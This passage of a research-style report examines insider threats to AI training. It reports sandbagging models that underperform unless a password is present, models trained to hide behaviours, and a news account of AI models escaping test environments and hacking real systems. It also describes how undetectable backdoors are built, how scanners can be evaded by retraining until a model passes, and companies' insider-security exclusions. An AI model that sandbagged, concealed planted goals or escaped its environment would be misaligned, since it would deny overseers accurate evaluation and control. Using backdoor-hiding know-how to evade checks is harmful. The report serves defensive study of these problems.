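Most of these experiments begin with the poisoned data already in the training set, but a real outsider has to get it there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. To avoid disturbing real sites, they inserted comments into stored copies of pages, then ran those copies through the tools that developers use to extract and filter text.

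About 3.4% of pages had comments. On those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of the text, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think automated posting could manage it. Even so, an outsider has to try hundreds of times more pages than the 250 documents needed to poison the model. An insider who can write directly to the training set avoids nearly all of this work.

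Later training can also weaken the effect of poisoning. Graf and colleagues poisoned small models to favour one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean data. About 40% of the bias remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with success rising from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest. The two studies planted different behaviour in models of different sizes, and neither result reliably predicts what would happen in the much larger models that companies sell.

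Chance also affects how well an attack works. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions produced backdoors that worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time. A dishonest trainer can repeat the training until the backdoor works, but an outsider usually gets one attempt, when the developer trains the model, and may never learn which documents entered the training data.

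Laboratory attacks also cannot show how often anyone attempts such tampering. The first open question listed at the end of Kegelmeyer's slides is whether it is realistic and has any historical precedent.

A failed attack in the laboratory is weak evidence of safety, because a different attack might have worked. Hu and colleagues tested poisoned documents written in two styles, keeping the trigger, the model size and the share of poisoned data (0.1%) the same. One style succeeded on 3.2% of requests and the other on 92.7%.

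## Can others detect what a dishonest trainer has planted?

A mail provider that pays an outside firm to train its spam filter can inspect the finished filter on its own computers. The firm controls the training completely, but it cannot change the provider's tests. How much an inspection reveals depends on how carefully the firm hid its work. For certain kinds of model, researchers have designed backdoors that no feasible inspection can find. Auditors have found many cruder backdoors in language models, but they have also flagged models that had none.

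### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications it kept back. But the company may have planted a backdoor that makes the classifier approve any application after a tiny change, such as a different last digit in the amount requested, and may secretly sell these changes to applicants.

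Their definition involves three procedures. Train is the honest one and returns a classifier h. Backdoor is the dishonest one and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn any input into a similar one that h̃ puts in the other class. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

Pr[T(h̃) = "suspicious"] − Pr[T(h) = "suspicious"]

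is negligible. Efficient means that the running time of T grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power as the size grows. An inspector who receives one of the two classifiers at random can then do no noticeably better than toss a coin.

In the black-box version of the definition, T can only query the classifier, while in the white-box version T also receives every parameter. T can measure accuracy in both versions, so an undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost unchanged, and the inputs that activate it must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

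### Locking a backdoor with a digital signature

For the black-box case, Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures, which software companies also use to show that an update is genuine. The owner of a private key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key.

The trainer takes any finished classifier and adds a signature check that runs alongside it. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of several numbers, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier and returns whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual.

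The altered classifier therefore differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found one of these inputs without the private key would have forged a signature, so any way to find the backdoor through queries is also a way to forge signatures. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Activated inputs don't reveal the key either, because a signature on one message doesn't help anyone sign another.

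Someone who reads the classifier's code might notice the signature check, although they couldn't produce an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check, but they show that some signature schemes fit into a neural network only four layers deep, so a trainer could build one into a larger network.

The bank might hope to erase the backdoor by training the network further. A trainer can prevent this by converting the network into one that has an extra layer and gives the same answers, but never changes under gradient descent, the usual training method. Changing any single parameter of the converted network has no effect on its answers, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent makes no updates.

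### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The white-box result covers models built on random features. The trainer draws m random lists of numbers, g₁ to gₘ, and uses each one to turn an input x into a feature. Only the weights w₁ to wₘ on these features come from the training data. The classifier returns the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ·x means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and bᵢ is a random shift.

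An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a bell curve. A dishonest one chooses a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as ½ or 1½. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. Suppose the terms of the sum for a loan application are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5. They add up to 0.7, so the classifier approves the loan. After the trainer adds k, the terms become −0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, which add up to −0.7, so the classifier refuses the loan.

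To detect the tampering, an inspector has to notice that numbers that appear to be drawn from a bell curve are evenly spaced along one secret direction among a great many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test for this could also solve lattice problems, such as finding unusually short steps between points of a grid in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption that is expected to withstand quantum computers. The result holds even if the inspector sees the parameters, the training data and the random numbers.

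The trainer can run exactly the program the client asked for, on the client's unaltered data, and tamper only with the random number generator. A proof of honest training would therefore also have to cover the random draws. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor can be reused by anyone who sees the same input before and after activation. They can subtract the original input from the activated one to obtain k, then use k on any other input.

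### Backdoors that unlimited computing cannot reveal

These backdoors are only computationally undetectable. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every possible key, and someone who discovered a fast algorithm for the underlying problem might find them too. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) construct a backdoor without this limitation. They prove that honest and dishonest training produce almost the same probability distribution over networks, parameters included. They measure closeness by the total variation distance, which is the largest value the difference in the definition above can take when T has unlimited computing power. If the distance is 0.1, an inspector who is equally likely to receive an honestly or dishonestly trained network can tell which it is at most 55% of the time.

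In one attack, the network's first layer multiplies the n numbers in the input by a fixed table of random numbers and returns m results, where m is much smaller than n. The dishonest trainer first picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws each row of the table from the usual bell curve, on the condition that multiplying the row by z gives almost zero. Adding z to an input then barely changes the first layer's output, and so barely changes the output of the whole network.

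Suppose a table has the single row (0.9, 1.4, −0.6, −0.1) and z is (+1, −1, −1, +1). The input (3, 5, 2, 7) gives 7.8. Adding z changes the input to (4, 4, 1, 8), which also gives 7.8. With four numbers, anyone could find z by trying all 16 patterns of signs. With 1,000 numbers, there are about 10³⁰¹ patterns, too many to try.

Even an inspector who could try them all would learn little, because an honest table almost certainly has patterns like z too, though the honest trainer doesn't know what they are. The distributions of honest and dishonest tables differ slightly, since the dishonest method favours tables with many such patterns. But when m is much smaller than n, the number of patterns varies little between tables, and the distance between the distributions is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that distinguishes the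 distributions nearly as well as this bound allows, so nobody can tighten the bound much.

The owner of z can take any input and produce a different one that the network treats as nearly identical. In an experiment with pictures of clothing, the network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed another picture of an ankle boot. An attacker might use such pairs to cause a false match or hide a real difference. Unlike the signature backdoor, however, this one doesn't let its owner choose an arbitrary output. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a developer reveals z to prove that they trained a model.

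They measure the backdoor's strength by comparing the smallest distance between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with the largest distance between outputs for any of the owner's pairs. The owner's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). By the same measure, the cosine backdoor of 2022 gives its owner no advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find more effective inputs without the key.

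The proofs rest on different assumptions and cover different models.

| Backdoor | What the inspector may see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, 2022 | Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Cosine features, 2022 | Everything in the model, and the training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Lattice problems are hard |
| ReLU features, 2022 | The same | One hidden layer of random units that turn negative values into zero | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network is hard |
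| Sign pattern, 2026 | Everything in the model, with unlimited computing | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to keep others from using it |

The 2026 result also requires that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image, and that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances by more than a limited factor. The condition on the first layer is more restrictive than these, because developers usually let training adjust every layer of a network.

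### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that cleans a model's answers whether or not the model has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The idea comes from 1980s research on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds numbers but gets 15% of questions wrong, and the user needs 7 + 5, which may be one of them. To keep the example small, the program works only with last digits. The user picks a random number u, say 4, and asks for 7 + 4 and 5 − 4 instead. The answers are 1 and 1, and the program adds these to get 2, the last digit of 12. This replaces one question that an attacker could foresee with three that depend on u. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user repeats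 the process with new values of u and takes the most common result.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, when the correct number is close to a linear function of the input. To get a clean answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with x*, runs the suspect model on both, and extends the line through its answers back to x*. If the points lie 2 and 3 units from x* and the answers are 10 and 13, the result is 4, whatever the model would have returned for x*. This works even if an attacker has corrupted the model's answers at x* and everywhere near it, because the defender chooses the points so that each, taken alone, looks like any other random input, and an accurate model is nearly always right on those. Repeating the process and taking the median corrects for the occasional bad answer.

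This takes no correctly labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with n, the number of features, whereas learning the linear function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to n. But small errors in the suspect model's answers can grow by a factor of about n, though a refined version reduces this somewhat if the noise in the correct labels isn't malicious. For shallow decision trees and some other simple rules, Goldwasser and colleagues can build an entire clean model. They use the suspect model to find out which features matter, and fresh, correctly labelled examples to work out how much each one matters.

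The defender in these results never sees the model's parameters and doesn't have to trust the trainer. But the defender has to know how inputs are distributed and that the correct labels follow a rule of the right kind, such as a linear one, and the attacker must not be able to change either. The defender also needs a few correct labels to check that the model is accurate on average. All of this is a trusted reference, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such defence can work for every distribution of data. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models, though the rule that separates spam from legitimate mail, for example, probably isn't linear.

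A simpler remedy, proposed in 2022, is to add different random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's answers. This removes any backdoor that depends on changes to the input much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise the client will add can plant a backdoor that needs larger changes.

### Conditions under which detection is possible

An inspector may do better by checking inputs as they arrive than by checking the model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, from the Alignment Research Center, study this as a game:

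1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks another function f* from the same class, which gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

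The defender sees the complete function and can use it to label any number of random inputs, but has no correct labels. The attacker also knows the defender's method.

The trigger has to be chosen at random, because otherwise the defender's task could be impossible. An attacker who could choose everything could make the two functions symmetric, so that the defender couldn't tell which was honest, much as in the case of the two worlds that share one training set. The result therefore doesn't cover trainers who choose the trigger themselves, as real ones often would.

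If the defender has unlimited computing power, reliable detection is possible if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension, a measure of how varied its functions are. The method adapts the voting that Hanneke and colleagues used against targeted poisoning. Suppose d is 10 and f and f* differ on at most one input in 10,000. The defender trains many new models, each on about 2,000 random inputs labelled by the suspect function. Each training set has at least an 80% chance of missing every input on which f and f* differ, so most of the new models learn the original behaviour. The defender rejects an incoming input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect function about it. With enough votes, the defender is right at least 98.5% of the time.

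Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, because a function that departs from a simple pattern on very few inputs is unusual in its class, and retraining removes the exception. A class with a VC dimension of a billion can contain functions with so many exceptions that one more doesn't stand out, unless the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

The voting method may take too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient detection is possible whenever the class can be learned efficiently from examples, and sometimes even when it can't. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defender only has to follow the input through the tree and count the questions. About one input in a million reaches any given final answer that is 20 yes/no questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 final answers, an ordinary input goes that deep less than 0.1% of the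 time, but a backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at least that deep in either the original tree or the altered one.

Circuits of reasonable size can represent practically any program, and an attacker can hide a backdoor in one by obfuscating it. Obfuscation scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. If such obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, then provably no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guess whether the circuit has a backdoor, even when given the whole circuit and the triggering input.

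### Auditing games with language models

In an auditing game, a red team secretly alters some language models and a blue team tries to find out what it did. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran a blinded auditing game in 2025. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic followed their example in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), but also let the red team prepare harmless models designed to cause false alarms.

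Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. The red team trained three benign models and two that sandbagged unless a password was present. One sandbagging model, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on almost every kind of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security exercises. Oak's password was a two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools.

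The blue team of three or four people had the full parameters of all five models, and a weak model they knew was honest. In the first phase they could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but not train anything. With a budget of 160 person-hours, they classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three benign models and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit for use. One of the benign models was the trusted weak model itself, padded with extra layers that did nothing, yet the team thought it was 95% likely to be sandbagging.

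In the second phase the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the team identified it. They also cleared one benign model, but reversed their earlier, correct judgement of Oak and finished with two correct out of five. They had run out of time to train Oak on the security exercises. Later analysis showed that this training would probably have exposed it.

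Training access mattered because a model that is hiding an ability can recover it from one example. Training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it was less useful for detecting them, since the benign models sometimes improved too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train this way as a precaution. They also point out that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

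In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured success over many more trials by using an AI system as the auditor. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI system to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did less well. One that was meant to push the model's internal state towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

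The tools' success depended heavily on how the models had acquired the behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues had trained them on documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. A dishonest trainer would choose the methods that are harder to detect. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

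### Backdoor scanners and false alarms

Scanners are programs that automatically check models for backdoors. The largest public effort to build them was TrojAI, which began work in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes more computing but was generally more successful.

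The best scanner for language models, BAIT, looks for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of it once given the first word. BAIT tries each word or piece of a word in the vocabulary as the start and checks what follows. In tests on 125 models, BAIT averaged 0.98 and adapted versions of earlier methods averaged 0.61, where the score is the probability that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

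Clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, so that a patch of grass works like a trigger nobody planted. Reese and colleagues report that such "natural trojans" often caused false alarms. Many scanners were also sensitive to details of training, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

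Later scanners have had the same difficulty. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose parameters are public. It tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples memorised in training, then looks for recurring phrases that might be triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives its results for backdoors with a fixed output. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's parameters with how it changed those of known clean models. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks add-ons for image generators by trying every entry in the vocabulary.

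| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, original version | All | 2 of 6 |
| The same, after rescaling | All | 0 of 6 |
| *TokenScanner* | 96.6% | 11.0% |

The two false alarms in the second row came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. Having no false alarms among 13 clean models is encouraging but weak evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

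Even a modest rate of false alarms is a problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 image add-ons contain a backdoor. At the rates in the table, *TokenScanner* would flag about 97 of those 100 and about 1,080 clean add-ons, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. It could still save an auditor work by cutting the number of add-ons to inspect from 10,000 to fewer than 1,200.

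A scanner that works on one kind of backdoor may fail on another. Microsoft's method needs the model to reproduce some of its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that step alone on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

The TrojAI teams could weaken backdoors by retraining a model or removing parts of it, but they could not be certain that nothing remained. A defender who finds a backdoor can instead discard the model, if there is another one to use.

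### Why successful scans do not contradict the theorems

An undetectability theorem shows that a trainer who uses a particular construction can plant a backdoor that no inspector of a certain kind will find. A high scanner score doesn't contradict this, because it measures how often the scanner found the backdoors in one collection of models, and the people who built the collections didn't use those constructions. They mostly planted backdoors by training on poisoned examples, which tends to leave traces. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues expected that a trainer who relied on poisoned data would probably fail to meet their definition of undetectability.

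Many of the behaviours in the audits also show up in ordinary use. The AI auditor in AuditBench reliably identified models trained to flatter people, just by talking to the models. A signature backdoor does nothing until somebody presents a valid signature, so an auditor has no comparable behaviour to notice.

The theorems also leave detection possible. The signature backdoor works in any model, but the proof covers only inspectors who can't see inside the model, and most of these scanners examine its internals. The white-box proofs of 2022 and 2026 cover inspectors who see everything, but not an ordinary language model whose layers all change during training. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result that does extend to some language models, but it is far from practical because even the honest versions must contain obfuscated programs. Nobody has proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor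 from every inspector of a standard chatbot, and no scanner's record rules it out.

Most tests of scanners are also easier than detecting a backdoor planted by a dishonest trainer who has studied them. One TrojAI team designed a method called GRASP, which changes how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that scanners that search by following gradients miss the trigger while the backdoor works as well as before. A trainer can run any published scanner and keep retraining until the model passes. TrojAI's evaluators tested scanners on models and triggers that the teams had never seen, but the programme left cryptographic backdoors to future research.

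## Do real security plans exclude insiders, and do insiders attack?

The companies that build the largest language models train them in-house, so a dishonest trainer there would be one of their own staff. An insider could harm such a company mainly by stealing the model or tampering with it. Stealing it means copying its parameters, usually called weights, while the original keeps working as before. Tampering means altering the model, its training or its instructions, so that everyone who uses it afterwards gets the altered version. Published security plans deal mostly with theft, and at least one doesn't cover theft by the employees who could most easily commit it.

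### Anthropic's 2025 exclusion

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, narrowed the range of insiders that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard has to stop. ASL-3 is a set of protections for models with certain dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but not state programmes that specifically target the company or about ten other groups with state-level resources.

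A footnote then excludes some employees from the threats the plan covers. Anthropic promises strong controls against "basic insider risk" but considers "mitigating risks from sophisticated or state-compromised insiders to be out of scope". It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has access to systems that process the weights, or who can request it for a limited time, regardless of skill. An expert hacker in the accounts department without such access would therefore count as a basic risk.

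The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its website, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two kinds of ability that call for the standard. The weapons risk it has in mind depends on many people getting an unguarded model, which it thinks is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It adds that the few employees who might be able to steal a model don't change the risk much. The other ability is doing all the work of a junior AI researcher. The main danger there is that AI systems themselves will sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

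The first reason leaves out how far a stolen model could spread. An employee who posted the weights online would give everybody a copy, and Anthropic acknowledges in the same policy that people could probably fine-tune away a released model's safeguards easily. A jailbreak may still be the more likely route. Neither reason covers a human insider who tampers with a model. The standard requires measures to keep untrusted code and hardware out of development, but whether the company meets it depends on how well it prevents theft.

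Critics also objected to the timing of the change, which came about a week before Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company had put the standard into effect for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Another complaint was that Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights, or how many employees could get access to one.

A later dispute concerned staff at the cloud providers whose computers store Anthropic's weights. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this promise must cover spies at the cloud providers, and that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them. According to the post, Anthropic seems to regard the providers' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, which would put the executives outside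 the promise. The post calls this use of the word "an extreme stretch". One commenter replied that the weights run inside locked-down environments, in data centres already designed to limit what their own staff can do.

The number of people the standard leaves out depends on the definition. One critic had expected 50 to 100, but estimated 2,000 to 3,000 if people at the cloud providers are included. Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in any year. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then about 10% with 100 people and 92% with 2,500.

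An insider who is out of scope can still face controls. In October 2024, Anthropic was planning to end permanent high-level access to the weights and require approval for temporary access. But under the 2025 footnote, anyone who can request temporary access is a sophisticated insider, so the standard doesn't require these controls to stop them.

### The policy now in force

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version it lists as current, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include a promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so the 2025 exclusion presumably still marks the minimum that Anthropic offers under ASL-3.

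The recommendations go much further. The most demanding apply when AI can replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A developer should then make a strong argument that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. The argument must cover both misuse of models and unauthorised changes to them, and the controls should apply to everyone up to the chief executive. The same wording appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the inclusion of the chief executive.

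An insider with maximal access is close to the fully informed insider of the impossibility proof. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that paused alone might fall behind less careful ones. At that stage, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. It promises to hold back development until it has a strong safety case, but only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

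A heading in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also claims that "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". This is the risk that a person or an AI system has tampered with a model to make it pursue goals its developers did not intend. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, whose author finds the argument unsatisfying, Anthropic argues that it would be difficult to insert a capable backdoor that escapes detection, and that few people would want to, because causing a catastrophe would not serve their own interests.

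The argument takes up less than a page of a 186-page report, while Anthropic spends about nine pages arguing that its models are unlikely to be able to evade its oversight. The argument's point about detection is reasonable for an employee who has to get a backdoor past colleagues' checks, but much weaker for one who can change those checks.

### RAND, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft

Companies often describe their security using a scale that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. The scale has five levels, from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Level 3 should stop insiders and criminal syndicates. It is therefore different from Anthropic's ASL-3, despite the similar name. Level 4, which Anthropic's recommendations mention, should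 withstand the routine operations of leading state agencies.

RAND designed the scale to measure protection against theft. Some of the same controls also hinder tampering, but a company could prevent theft of its weights and still leave an engineer able to alter them.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches RAND's levels, which here also concern theft, to dangerous abilities. It recommends level 2, which is meant to stop opportunistic professional hackers, for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for those that could automate it. RAND's definitions include protection against insiders only from level 3 up, so the framework recommends it only for models that can greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

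OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also from 2025, describes kinds of control, such as restricting access and securing software development, rather than listing which attackers are in and out of scope. These controls can obstruct both theft and tampering. Unlike Anthropic's footnote, however, the list doesn't make clear how powerful an insider the controls are supposed to stop.

Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for machine learning, first published in 2019, is mainly useful for thinking about tampering. Microsoft advises engineers to assume that an attacker may have compromised the training data and the organisation that supplied it, and to include the systems that store the data in their analysis. An employee who secretly edits the data fits this assumption, so engineers can consider that attack without first deciding who counts as an insider. The guidance helps engineers look for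 weaknesses but isn't a standard that a company can pass or fail.

### Reported cases

The best-known accusation of tampering with training comes from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in Beijing's Haidian District court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

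ByteDance alleges that Tian, a doctoral student working in its commercial technology team, tampered with the code of a research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. It dismissed him in August, so if the allegation is true, he kept his access for weeks after the tampering began. He was junior but skilled. Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, reports that a paper he had written with colleagues at the company won a prize at a leading machine learning conference days after news broke that ByteDance was suing him.

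The extent of the damage is uncertain. Rumours on Chinese social media described heavy losses, but Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company denied it had lost millions of dollars or that thousands of processors had been disrupted. ByteDance also said that the interference had not affected its official projects or other business. A company has reasons to play down harm to its products in public and to emphasise its losses in court. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that the court had accepted the case by late November 2024, which does not mean that it had found the accusation true. The suit was still pending in early December.

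Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involved the instructions given to its chatbot Grok, not the model's training. In February 2025, users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found one to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said somebody had changed the instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process.

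Whoever made these changes needed permission to edit a short text that Grok receives with every conversation, but could make them without changing the training data or the weights. The public noticed both times, because the instructions affected answers that anyone could read. xAI did not name the person responsible for the May change, and outsiders had only the company's word that it was unauthorised.

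In a newer case, insiders misused models rather than stealing weights or tampering. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, then used them for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes. The way in had been open for several weeks. Anthropic says the contractors did not take any weights or customer data, or break into its core networks.

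AI agents with write access to research systems can now be insiders too. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies escaped their internal test environments in the summer of 2026, and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective.

### What can be inferred from so few cases

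If the companies' accounts are right, people with legitimate access sometimes misuse it, and they don't need to be omnipotent to do so. An intern could disrupt a project by changing its code, and an xAI employee could change what a popular chatbot told the public by editing a few sentences. The ByteDance case also weakens the argument that self-interest will deter insiders, since a promising researcher allegedly risked his career over a grievance about resources. But sabotaging a project out of anger is far from trying to cause a catastrophe, and none of these cases shows that an insider has tried to cause one.

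The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed and a company or journalist made public. A backdoor that an employee planted carefully might never appear among them. Suppose insiders make ten crude attempts and ten careful ones, and companies detect 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the careful ones. Even if companies publish everything they find, the record will contain nine crude attacks and one careful one.

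These cases don't show how often insiders attack either. To estimate that, a researcher would need to know how many people had similar access, for how long, and what share of attacks go undetected. A company may have never caught an insider because its staff are honest or because its monitoring is poor.

### Should a standard leave out the most powerful insiders?

Companies have sound reasons to leave some insiders out of a standard. A useful standard describes something a company can achieve and an auditor can check. No defence inside the system can stop a fully informed insider, so a company could not keep a promise to stop one. Researchers limit the attackers in their tests for much the same reason. With an explicit exclusion, customers and regulators also know where the protection ends, and the company can spend its security budget on attackers it has a realistic chance of stopping.

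This argument supports a narrow exclusion better than a broad one. Many of the people Anthropic excluded in 2025 are far from omnipotent. An engineer who can request an hour's access to the weights may not be able to approve their own request, delete the record of it or copy a huge file without setting off an alarm. A company could reasonably promise to stop such an engineer. The earlier version of the standard kept these engineers in scope and excluded only those working for a foreign state at a high level of sophistication.

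Excluding powerful insiders from a security plan is more dangerous for tampering than for theft. Anthropic's argument that only a few employees could steal a model offers little reassurance about tampering, because a single employee who alters a model can affect everyone who uses it. If that model also helps to train the next one or check its safety, the damage could spread further. A customer who hears that a model meets a high security standard may assume that someone has assessed the risk of tampering, but the standard covers only theft.

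A company can resolve much of this by keeping its theft standard narrow and writing a separate standard for tampering that states which insiders it covers. Anthropic's 2026 recommendations come close to such a standard, since they cover changes to models by anyone up to the chief executive, but no developer, including Anthropic, has to follow them.

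## How can an insider's power be divided or checked?

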